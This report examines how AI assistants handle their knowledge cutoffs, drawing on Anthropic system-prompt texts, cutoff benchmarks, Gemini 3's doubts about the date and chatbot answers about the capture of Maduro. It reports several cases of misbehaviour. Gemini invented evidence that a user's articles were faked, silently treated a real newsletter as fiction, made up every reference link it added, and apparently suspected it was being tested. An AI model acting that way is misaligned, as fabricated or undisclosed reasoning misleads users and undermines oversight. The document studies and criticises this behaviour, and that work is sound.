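This section is missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt that Anthropic published for 16 April, from the 30 October version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), and from the published prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

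A model can misquote its instructions, so an extracted prompt is weaker evidence than a published one. But this extraction has some support, because it contained a second new section, "tool_discovery", just before the cutoff passage. Anthropic's published April text also lacks that section, but the published October text has it in the same place, so whoever extracted the prompt in April had apparently found real text that Anthropic had not yet published.

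In September, Willison found another sign of unpublished instructions. He asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned, and the reply included rules for using it. According to the reply, the full prompt also contained extra blocks for whichever features were turned on, including guidelines for web search and citations. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left crucial parts of the prompt unpublished.

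The extracted instruction begins by stating that Claude has the web search tool, so the app may add it only when search is on. That would explain why Anthropic wrote the published passage as though search might be off. A model with search on would then receive both texts, because the extracted Opus 4.7 prompt still has a cutoff section. Under the search instruction, the model should search before answering, while under the cutoff section it should give its latest stored information and point the user to search. The search instruction comes first and is worded more strongly, but Anthropic has left the model to reconcile the two. Anyone studying Claude's policy from the archive alone would seriously misunderstand it.

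A year earlier, the instructions had restricted searching much more. Willison's 2025 notes on Claude 4 cover search instructions that people had extracted from that model. Claude was to search only when the information lay beyond its cutoff, changed quickly or had to be live, and to answer stable questions from memory. For questions in between, such as the population of a city, and when it was unclear whether a search was needed, Claude was to answer first and then offer to search.

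Those rules required the model to judge how fast a fact changes and how well it knows the answer. Models may be poor at both. The open models that Piryani and colleagues tested usually misjudged how soon an answer would change, and a model's confidence in an officeholder's name doesn't fall when that person resigns. Under the 2025 rules, Claude could easily treat a question about a prime minister as one to answer from memory, since most prime ministers last longer than a few months. Under "search first", Claude has the simpler task of judging whether a question is about the current state of the world.

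This simpler test can lose points under the earlier scoring. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, a 0.2-point penalty for searching, and a 95% chance that searching leads to the right answer, searching scores 0.60 on average. For a post that gets a new holder every five years, Opus 5 in November 2026 scores 0.68 from memory, so searching is slightly wasteful. Haiku 4.5 scores about −0.2 from memory, so it should clearly search.

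But Opus 5 lacks the turnover rate for some posts. If this post actually changes hands every year, the score for answering from memory falls to about −0.36. Wrongly trusting memory loses 0.96 points, compared with 0.08 for a needless search, so a blanket instruction to search is sensible even if most searches turn out to be unnecessary.

The instruction is still too broad if the model takes it literally. The capital of France is a fact about the present-day world, but nobody needs to search for it. The instruction also doesn't help with questions that don't appear to be about the present, such as the blood lead example. Nor is it evidence of how often Claude searches, which researchers have to measure.

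### The facts that Anthropic still states

While the election paragraph was disappearing from most prompts, Anthropic was adding to more of them the fact that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline has been permanently disconnected. When Claude suggests support for someone with an eating disorder, it should name the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead. This line was in the Opus 4.6 prompt by February 2026. Haiku 4.5's prompt lacked it in January but had it by October, and the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts also have it.

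NEDA closed its helpline in 2023, well before any of these models' cutoffs, so this is another correction of something their training data should have covered. Years of leaflets, articles and web pages had recommended the helpline, and many are still online. A model trained on them could confidently recommend a helpline that has closed.

The general rule would help little here. Nothing in a request for help suggests that the answer has changed, so a model would have no particular reason to mention its cutoff. A person in distress is also unlikely to check a phone number, and may not try a second one if the first doesn't work. The correction takes one sentence and rarely needs updating, because the line has closed permanently. The closure also has few consequences for the model to work out, unlike a change of government.

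Stating facts in the prompt has limits. Anthropic names the replacement organisation but doesn't give its phone number, so Claude must remember the number or look it up. If the Alliance closed its own line, Claude would send people to the wrong place under every one of these prompts until someone at Anthropic noticed.

In July 2026, Anthropic added a very different correction to Opus 5's system prompt, a notice about US export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended access three days later to comply with the controls. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, before these events. Willison (2026) quotes the notice and says it is meant to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls.

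In this case, the general rule would have led Claude to tell users that it could neither confirm nor deny that its own developer had withdrawn two models. Some users would probably have taken that for evasion, as some did when Meta AI refused to discuss the Trump shooting.

Anthropic also wrote this notice more carefully than the election paragraph. Anthropic dates each event and explains that Claude knows about them only from the notice. It adds that the situation may have changed since, so Claude should look for newer information when it can search. The election paragraph calls Trump the current president with no expiry date, and that description will be wrong by 20 January 2029 at the latest.

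Coverage is uneven here as well. Haiku 4.5's prompt had the notice by October, but the Opus 4.7 prompt of 30 October did not, even though its knowledge ends in January 2026. Users could get different answers about the suspension depending on which model they picked.

Keeping stated facts current takes regular work. Anthropic issued three versions of Haiku 4.5's prompt in the five weeks to 9 November, and many of the changes updated lists of models and products. Some lines go stale anyway. In July, Anthropic told Opus 5 that users might be confused about a system that redirects some questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5, because "it's very recent!" The same words were still in the November prompt.

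For children's medicines, Anthropic chose a stricter general rule instead of a list of doses. As of October 2026, Haiku 4.5 may take a child's dose only from the product's label, which it must find through search or get from the user. Without the label, it may not state any amount, even one it remembers, and should refer the person to a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Opus 5 has a similar rule. This fits the scoring. If the penalty for a wrong dose is 99 times the reward for a right one, a model would need more than a 99% chance of being right before answering from memory, and it has no dependable way to verify that.

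Stating a fact in the system prompt therefore seems justified when a model is likely to be confidently wrong about it, the user probably won't check, and the fact is unlikely to change again soon. The helpline meets all three conditions. The election result may have met the first for some models, but any user with search on could have found the answer without the prompt stating it. Lists of current products don't meet the third, so Anthropic has to keep rewriting them.

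### One question under three instructions

Suppose Berg replaced Dahl as prime minister in September 2026. In November a user asks Claude Opus 5, "Can you draft a letter to the prime minister about my visa, with the right name at the top?" The model's reliable knowledge ends in May, when Dahl was in office.

If the system prompt states a fact, such as "Berg became prime minister on 14 September 2026", Claude addresses the letter to Berg without a search or a warning. But someone at Anthropic would need to have added that line, which is unlikely for a small country, and the line covers only the prime minister. If the user wants to copy in the immigration minister, Claude may well name a member of Dahl's cabinet.

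Under the general rule, the result depends on whether Claude notices that a drafting task requires knowing who currently holds an office. If it notices, it addresses the letter to Dahl and adds that Dahl was prime minister as of May 2026, that this may have changed, and that the user can turn on web search to check. If it doesn't, the user gets a letter to the wrong person with no warning. If the user then objects that Berg took over in September, Claude can't confirm that but has no reason to argue. It can put Berg's name on the letter and suggest checking it before posting.

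With "search first", Claude should look up the prime minister before writing anything, because who holds a role is one of the examples in the instruction. It finds Berg's appointment, uses the right name and can check the immigration minister in the same way. The user waits a little longer. The model still has to recognize the factual question inside the request and rely on the search results when they contradict what it learned in training.

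## Testing whether models know where their knowledge ends

Anthropic's general rule works only if a model can tell which questions fall outside its knowledge. Researchers have tested this by turning search off and asking models about events with known dates. They record the event date after which the model stops answering correctly and the one after which it starts replying "I don't know", and the two dates are often far apart.

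### How LLMLagBench finds a cutoff

For their benchmark, LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from them, and people kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could have reliably predicted before the news broke. One is about the name of the man a gunman killed outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo, which never changes. The final set has about seven questions for each week of news.

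The prompt told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek V3 then compared each reply with the reference answer and gave 2 points for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none. It also flagged refusals in a separate pass. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

With the questions in date order, the scores should drop where the training data ends. Single scores are noisy, so the researchers used an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) to find changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimise

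total cost of the segments + β × number of changepoints

PELT often measures a segment's error as the sum of squared distances between its scores and their average. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding changepoints just to fit noise. Suppose ten questions in a row score 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. As one segment, they average 1 and have an error of 8. If they are split in the middle, the halves average 1.8 and 0.2, and their total error is 1.6. The split reduces the error by 6.4, so the algorithm makes it if β is below 6.4. PELT can find any number of changepoints, so it can detect knowledge that fades in stages.

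### Refusing and guessing after the cutoff

The researchers tested 35 models. After the last changepoint, the share of questions that a model refused ranged from 13% to 99% among those with a detectable drop. These seven show the range:

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured changepoints | Refusals after the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
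| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar and Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb and Sep 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

(For Grok 4's own statement, the paper gives November 2023 in its text and October 2023 in its results table.)

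OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted about two thirds of the questions after its changepoint, despite the instruction not to speculate. Its average score there was 0.19 out of 2, so most of those answers must have been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always responded that it didn't know. Size may matter too, since the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 46% of late questions and the 4-billion version refused 13%.

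Claude Sonnet 4 was also cautious about events it had some knowledge of. At its first changepoint, in February 2023, its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% and its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, although its training data covers the period between that changepoint and the second. If refusals score zero, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 both before and after the first changepoint, so the drop came from answering less often. The scores can't show how many of the refused questions it would have got right.

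A model that refuses most of the questions on this test can still give users stale answers. The questions ask openly about news events, and many include a date. The question about lead in factory workers' blood had no such clue. Llama 3.1 answered it from outdated standards with no sign of doubt, although it refused 86% of the benchmark's late questions.

### Why models report a cutoff that is too early

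Grok 4 had good knowledge of the news up to late 2024 but gave its cutoff as a year earlier. Models usually err in this direction. Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. When asked for their cutoff, 17 of those models gave an earlier date than the developer had, six gave the same month and none gave a later date.

A model has no record of when its training data ends, so it has to produce the date as it would any other fact. It probably learns the date in post-training, as it does the current year. In the two open models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, the most likely year had a probability of only about 5% before post-training and above 50% afterwards. If the post-training examples don't include the right cutoff, the model will probably repeat one that is common in its training text.

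The wrong dates fit this explanation. The model gpt-oss-120b reported September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Lite reported October 2021. Millions of web pages quote early ChatGPT replies, so newer models may have learned the date from them. Training data also contains relatively little about the months just before a model's cutoff, which could make its knowledge seem to end sooner than it does.

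Some later models report their cutoff more accurately. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for its cutoff, and it gave October 2024, one month later than OpenAI's stated date. Still, developers shouldn't rely on a model for this date when they can state it in one line of the system prompt.

### Why knowledge fades before the stated date

The months just before a cutoff are thinly covered partly because people have had little time to write about them, and partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data*. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, saved the version from each month between April 2016 and April 2023, and measured how well open models predicted each version. They called the best-predicted month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

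One of these models, RedPajama, had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best predicted the versions from mid-2019. The researchers found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data was from before 2023. Web crawls had picked up old copies of articles, and the filters meant to remove duplicates missed copies with small differences, such as new citation numbers. If Berg replaced Dahl as prime minister three months before the cutoff, the training data could contain one version of an article naming Berg and thirty naming Dahl.

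Cheng and colleagues' method is poor at finding where a model's training data ends. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to 13 models, its estimates were off from the true training cutoff by an average of 2.7 years. But Cheng and colleagues were measuring which version of a source a model matches best, and that version can be years older than the newest text the model has read.

Twenty-one of the 35 models in LLMLagBench had two changepoints. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that each changepoint may mark the end of a training phase. Developers do use data of different ages in different phases. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026.

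This probably isn't the whole explanation. Eleven of the models, from nine developers, have a changepoint dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same fortnight. They may have used the same public web data, or the benchmark's questions may get harder at that point. Claude Sonnet 4 is one of the eleven, so its first changepoint is weak evidence about how Anthropic trained it.

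### Audits of effective cutoffs in 2026

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured effective cutoffs with economic data. The test gives a model a past month and asks 20 times how things turned out. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the model's recall rate is above 10%. Jia tested 15 models and discarded the results for three small ones that were only guessing. The other 12 had effective cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025.

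Seven of the 12 models had an official cutoff date. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official date for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for one. GPT-5.5's knowledge faded in June 2025, six months before its official date. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia used Anthropic's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the official date, and the measured cutoffs were still three and four months earlier.

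Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff is early 2025, but its effective cutoff in Jia's test was October 2024, just before the US presidential election. This may help explain why Anthropic tells the model who won. The evidence is only suggestive, because Jia tested recall of economic outcomes, which is different from recalling an election.

A model can also have different effective cutoffs for different subjects. Llama 3.1 70B's effective cutoff matched Meta's stated date of December 2023 in Jia's test, but its last changepoint on LLMLagBench's news questions was September 2023. Qian and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3.3 70B on US financial figures, and its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing for figures from after mid-2021.

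These gaps affect the earlier estimate for a post that changes hands every five years. Ten months after the stated cutoff, the chance of a change was about 15%. If the model's knowledge faded eight months before the stated cutoff, the gap is 18 months and the chance rises to 26%. An assistant should therefore allow a margin of several months, even when it knows its official cutoff.

### How a model comes to reply "I don't know"

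In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that some features representing an inability to answer are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. Other features respond to familiar people and things and suppress these default features.

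The model recognised Michael Jordan's name and answered basketball when asked which sport he plays. It declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. The same error can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It apparently recognised his name strongly enough to suppress the refusal but didn't know the fact it was asked for.

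This suggests that new events involving famous people are a hard case. If an unknown person wins an election after the cutoff, the name is unfamiliar, so the model still refuses by default. If police arrest a famous president, the model recognises the name and has plenty of older material to answer from, none of it about the arrest. This is an inference, because the experiments tested familiar and unfamiliar names, not recent events. But Pęzik and colleagues describe a reply of this kind. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might respond that he was still alive as of 2025, although he had died that March. They warn that the automatic judge could give this reply a high score.

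Qian and colleagues tested how well a model's claims to know something match what it knows. They used 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, economic statistics and interest rate decisions. In one test, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that counted towards the score, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. But it claimed to know only 38% of the full set, and it chose the right value for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know.

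GPT-5 was much better at recognising when facts came from after its measured cutoff, and disclaimed knowledge of nearly all of them. Llama 3.3 70B disclaimed 78%. A date in the question probably makes this easier, because the model can compare it with the cutoff it has learned. GPT-5's tendency to disclaim facts from before its cutoff may also be partly reasonable, since someone who can pick a share price from four options might still hesitate to claim they know it to the cent.

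Stale facts are harder to recognise because the question often gives no clue that the answer has changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters on questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something. The models' confidence barely helped identify facts that had changed since the cutoff. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, methods based on confidence or apparent correctness picked the changed one between 49% and 56% of the time on average.

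The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for changed facts. It picked the right fact between 80% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. On questions where the probe scored 91%, a formula based on how often each post had changed hands, like the one used for the prime minister, scored 71%. When the researchers could check only a fifth of the answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty.

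The training data can't contain the changes, so the probe may be picking up signs that a change was likely, but the experiments don't establish where the signal comes from. They do suggest that the models didn't use the signal when answering. A developer could try using such a probe to decide when an assistant should search, though nobody has shown that it works in the largest models.

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test isn't specific to post-cutoff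 events, so these rates don't show how the models handle recent news. A low rate also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would score 0%.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU and California both require developers to publish some dates for their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers give the latest date on which they collected data and the period their web crawling covered. Under California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to the public there must state when they collected their datasets, whether collection is continuing, and when they first used the data in development.

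These disclosures can be vague or missing. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed six models' cutoffs for *RE-SEARCH*, which tested the models on research papers they had not seen. In its public summary for its V4 models, DeepSeek said only that it had collected some of the data no later than about May 2025, while Jia's audit put the effective cutoff in July. The researchers found no stated date for a Qwen model and used Jia's estimate. *Beyond Passing Tests* also found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined.

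Even a precise collection date may be a poor guide to how current a model's answers are. A crawler may collect a page in May 2025 that last changed in 2019. Neither law requires developers to test what their models know about each period, although Qian and colleagues recommend that developers publish such tests alongside the official cutoff. A date in a public summary also won't change an assistant's answers unless the developer gives that date to the model.

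## Gemini 3 and the year 2025: when a model doubts the date

A model may reject today's date even when a user states it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw this in November 2025 when he tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its public launch. Other users soon reported similar behaviour, in some cases even though the system prompt gave the correct date and the model had a working search tool.

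### An argument about the year

The review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's account of telling Gemini that it was 2025. Gemini insisted that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it accused him of faking them all with generative AI and listed supposed signs of this in real Wikipedia entries and Google Image Search thumbnails.

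Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. It also apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

A model without search has some reason to doubt a user's claims, but Gemini went further and invented evidence against Karpathy. Anthropic's general rule for Claude would have worked better. A model following it would have neither confirmed nor denied the date and would have suggested turning on web search, which was what Karpathy needed to do.

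Karpathy guessed that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. That may explain his case, but not that of Alice Blair, who asked Gemini 3 to edit a piece for her AI newsletter. Her post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In the summarised reasoning that Google shows users, the model treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction. One reason was that the text mentioned GPT-5, which the model treated as nonexistent.

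The model then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. Blair had asked for help with the writing, so this probably did little harm. But an editor who mistakes a news report for fiction will check whether it reads well and is consistent, and has no reason to point out a factual error.

### Right answers from strange reasoning

Turning on search ended Karpathy's argument, but it doesn't always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, February 2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro about current events with search available. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had treated the search results as a likely sign of "alternate reality or satire" because they contained 2026 dates and referred to a second Trump term.

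When asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini 3 reasoned that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were hypothetical. When asked about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. It planned to answer as if the results were true and add a disclaimer only if necessary.

jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time and tokens on the way. The risk is greater when the reasoning affects what the model looks for. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered that the user might want a forecast written up as current news. An answer written on that basis could present scheduled events as things that had already happened.

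These are striking examples that users picked out, and nobody counted how often the problem occurred. But the reports are numerous and cover more than one model:

- In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 noticed dates in 2025 and put them down to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user objected, it apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away, according to *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*.
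- A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, accepted Gemini Pro's offer to add references to a website. Every link was made up, and the model explained that it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user working links, according to *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*.

As far as their posts show, none of these users was testing Gemini 4, Google's current generation. On the AA-Omniscience test, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, far more than either Gemini 4 model. A model that admits ignorance more often may also be less likely to invent reasons why a newspaper is fake, but the test doesn't measure that.

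### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the model gave its stored knowledge too much weight. Suppose it puts the chance that the year is really 2025 at 1 in 1,000, and thinks it is only twice as likely to see a convincing article if the year is 2025 as if the user is faking. Each article then doubles the odds, so ten independent articles would bring them to about even. But articles from one user aren't independent, because someone who faked the first could have faked the rest, so Karpathy might have had to paste in many more than ten.

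The user has much less control over search results. If each result is 100 times as likely to appear when the year is 2025 as when it is not, two independent results move the odds that it is 2025 from 1 in 1,000 to about 10 to 1 in favour. This would explain why searching convinced the model when Karpathy's articles had not. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Gemini weighs evidence this way.

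On this account, the model's real mistake is starting with too high a probability that the year is 2024. Google Cloud's page for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, lists its knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Nobody can talk to a finished model before its training data ends, so no user of that model can be writing in 2024. The model should start by assuming that months or years have passed since its cutoff. But the post-training examples that taught it the year may all treat the present as 2024.

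Another possible cause, though this is conjecture, is training against trickery. Developers try to make models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. A model trained to treat strange material as suspect may also reject news that is strange but true.

According to the review that quotes Karpathy, Blair speculates that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on evaluations that it came to treat every situation as a test, and that nobody corrected this because it raised test scores. In its replies to her, the model often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment at 99% or more. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%. Because these estimates vary so much, they are poor evidence of what drives the model's behaviour.

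Blair also found that Gemini could reproduce a marker string from the files of a benchmark called BIG-bench. The string is there so that developers can keep those files out of training data. Gemini's ability to reproduce it suggests that Google trained on benchmark material, but the string also appears in ordinary posts about benchmarks. Dave Orr, a Google employee, confirmed that the company filters out the contents of tests and doesn't search for the string, so the model could have learned it without seeing the tests.

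### Google's advice to developers

Google addresses the problem in its guide to writing prompts. For Gemini 3 Flash, it recommends adding text to the system instructions, including these two clauses:

- For time-sensitive questions, the model must follow the date it has been given when it writes search queries. The clause ends "Remember it is 2026 this year."
- "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025."

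Most of the date clause is a general rule that will stay useful as the world changes. It also prevents a real error, since a model that thinks it is 2024 may search for "best laptops 2024". But the clause's last sentence states the current year, so it will be wrong after 31 December 2026. Google has already had to update it once, when it gave the year as 2025. If a developer copies the clause and forgets about it, the prompt will soon give one year in the timestamp and another in the reminder.

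The developer has to change the cutoff clause only when switching to a newer model. Neither clause covers what the model should conclude from the two dates. Gemini could follow both, search for news from 2026 and still treat the results as satire.

Software can supply the date automatically. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) found that the Gemini API, like Claude's, relies on the developer to provide the date, and used a script to add the current time to the system instructions with each request.

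Giving a model the correct date doesn't give it knowledge of recent events. In *Gemini lives in 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, Spaceaveiro described setting the right date in AI Studio and still getting no recent information. The fix suggested in reply was to turn on "Grounding with Google Search", which connects the model to web results.

### Changing only the date

Adding a date to the prompt can affect answers to questions unrelated to the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and following instructions, changing only the date in the system prompt. Repeating a run with the same date gave identical text, so any difference in the answers between dates was caused by the date.

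Changing the date from one to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. The overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. For example, if four answers on a 96-question test switched from right to wrong and two switched the other way, the score would fall by two questions. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once did.

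The researchers then searched about 3.7 million date strings, including impossible ones such as 31 February, for those that disrupted each model most. Scores fell by a statistically significant amount for only two models, both from Meta's Llama 3 series. A date in 1941 lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2's score on the multiple-choice questions by almost 19 points, and one in 3846 lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score by 36.5 points. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly lowered any model's score.

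Much of the damage came from refusals. The Llama models often declined to answer, citing a mismatch between the date and their cutoff, although the questions had nothing to do with the date. Meta's template for both models puts a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date, so the conflict between them is a likely cause. When the researchers set the cutoff in Llama 3.2's prompt earlier than the damaging dates, most of the loss disappeared.

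That can't be the whole explanation. Moving the cutoff to the year 3000, so that the dates fell before it, also removed 40% to 61% of the loss. The other four models didn't refuse in this way, although their templates state a cutoff too. The year alone doesn't explain the losses either. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered Llama 3.1's score on the mathematics or multiple-choice questions by more than 5.2 points. The losses therefore depended on particular date strings in particular models, and the researchers could only partly explain why.

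These results don't give developers of assistants a reason to leave out the date. They matter more to people who compare models, because none of the eleven widely used testing systems that Zahran and colleagues examined keeps the date fixed by default. A researcher who reruns a test a week later may therefore get different answers without having changed anything.

### Accepting true evidence and resisting false evidence

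An older Gemini model also showed disbelief in a controlled experiment. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current events pages about events in 2024 and 2025, all of which fell after the cutoffs of the seven models in the study. They kept only claims that the models had judged wrongly from memory, then showed the models correct evidence from the sources Wikipedia cited.

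A separate test used older claims that a model had judged correctly from memory. The researchers gave the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by swapping names in the real evidence or reversing its meaning. The last column below combines the results for answers the model gave consistently and answers that varied between runs.

| Model | Still wrong after correct evidence about a new event | Gave up a right answer after false evidence |
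|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Every claim in the test on new events was true, so a model that believed whatever it read would have made no mistakes. Llama 3 8B did very well on that test, but its results with false evidence suggest that it believed almost everything it read.

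Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected nearly three quarters of the true reports about new events and still abandoned 45% of its correct answers when shown false evidence. DeepSeek did better on both tests. Rejecting new events therefore did little to protect Gemini against false evidence, and making a model more likely to accept recent news needn't make it easier to mislead about other subjects. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model balanced accepting true reports and resisting false evidence much better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

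Gemini accepted the correction 29% of the time when its original answer had been the same in every run and 24% of the time when it had varied, so its errors don't seem to come from firm beliefs about the events. DeepSeek, by contrast, accepted it 47% of the time when its answer had been consistent and 68% when it had varied. Gemini's results would fit a general tendency to reject claims about later events, although Sun and colleagues didn't test for one. They also asked only for true-or-false verdicts, and several of the models are small or now old.

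### Expecting the present to look surprising

Google's clauses lacked an instruction on how to interpret unfamiliar news. A developer could add something like: "Much has changed since your training data ended. Expect officeholders, products and events you don't recognise. Surprise alone is not a sign of fakery or of a test." This wording is general, so it never needs updating. None of these studies tested such an instruction, and a model might ignore it as Gemini 3 ignored the date.

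Taken too far, the instruction would make a model accept any claim. Google's guide includes an extreme version, a third clause for developers who want answers based only on documents they supply. It tells the model to treat those documents as "the absolute limit of truth". That suits a tool for answering questions about a company's own manuals, but an assistant that treated web pages this way would repeat the hoaxes it found.

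A model can guard against this by checking whether the passage of time could explain the conflict. If its training data lists Dahl as prime minister and a news site lists Berg, an election or resignation would explain both, so the news site is probably right. If a page states that Dahl was never prime minister, time can't explain the difference, and the model should rely on the many older sources it was trained on unless it finds strong evidence against them. Most of the false evidence in the fact-checking study was of this second kind, because it contradicted claims that fact-checkers had already settled.

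How much a model should trust evidence about the date also depends on the source. A date in the system prompt deserves more trust than one in a pasted article because it comes from the developer. Reports from several independent outlets are stronger evidence than ten articles supplied by one user. A model can resist prompt injection without doubting the news, because it can accept a page's account of events while ignoring instructions hidden in it.

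How much checking a claim needs depends on what the user wants to do with it. If someone asks for a letter dated 2026, the model can use that date. If someone says that the safe dose of a medicine went up last month, the model should look it up before relying on it. To answer an algebra question, the model doesn't need to know what year it is, and this is the kind of question the Llama models got wrong.

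## The capture of Nicolás Maduro: four chatbots and wider audits of news answers

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, an event that would seem very unlikely given a model's training data. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the US had done this, and two replied that it had not happened.

### One question before nine in the morning

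*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, quotes Wired's account of a test of four chatbots. A little before 9 am Eastern time, Wired asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, a question that presupposed both events. It also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers".

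Reliable reports were already online. An Associated Press story about the strike and the capture (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026) is timestamped 8:35 am on Fortune's website.

Claude first replied that it had no record of the event as of its training cutoff, then searched the web and corrected itself. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, writes that Google's chatbot did not get the question wrong either.

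ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." It then listed what had "actually" happened: no invasion, no arrest, and Maduro still in power. It also described recent tensions between the two countries and offered reasons for the user's "confusion", including sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action.

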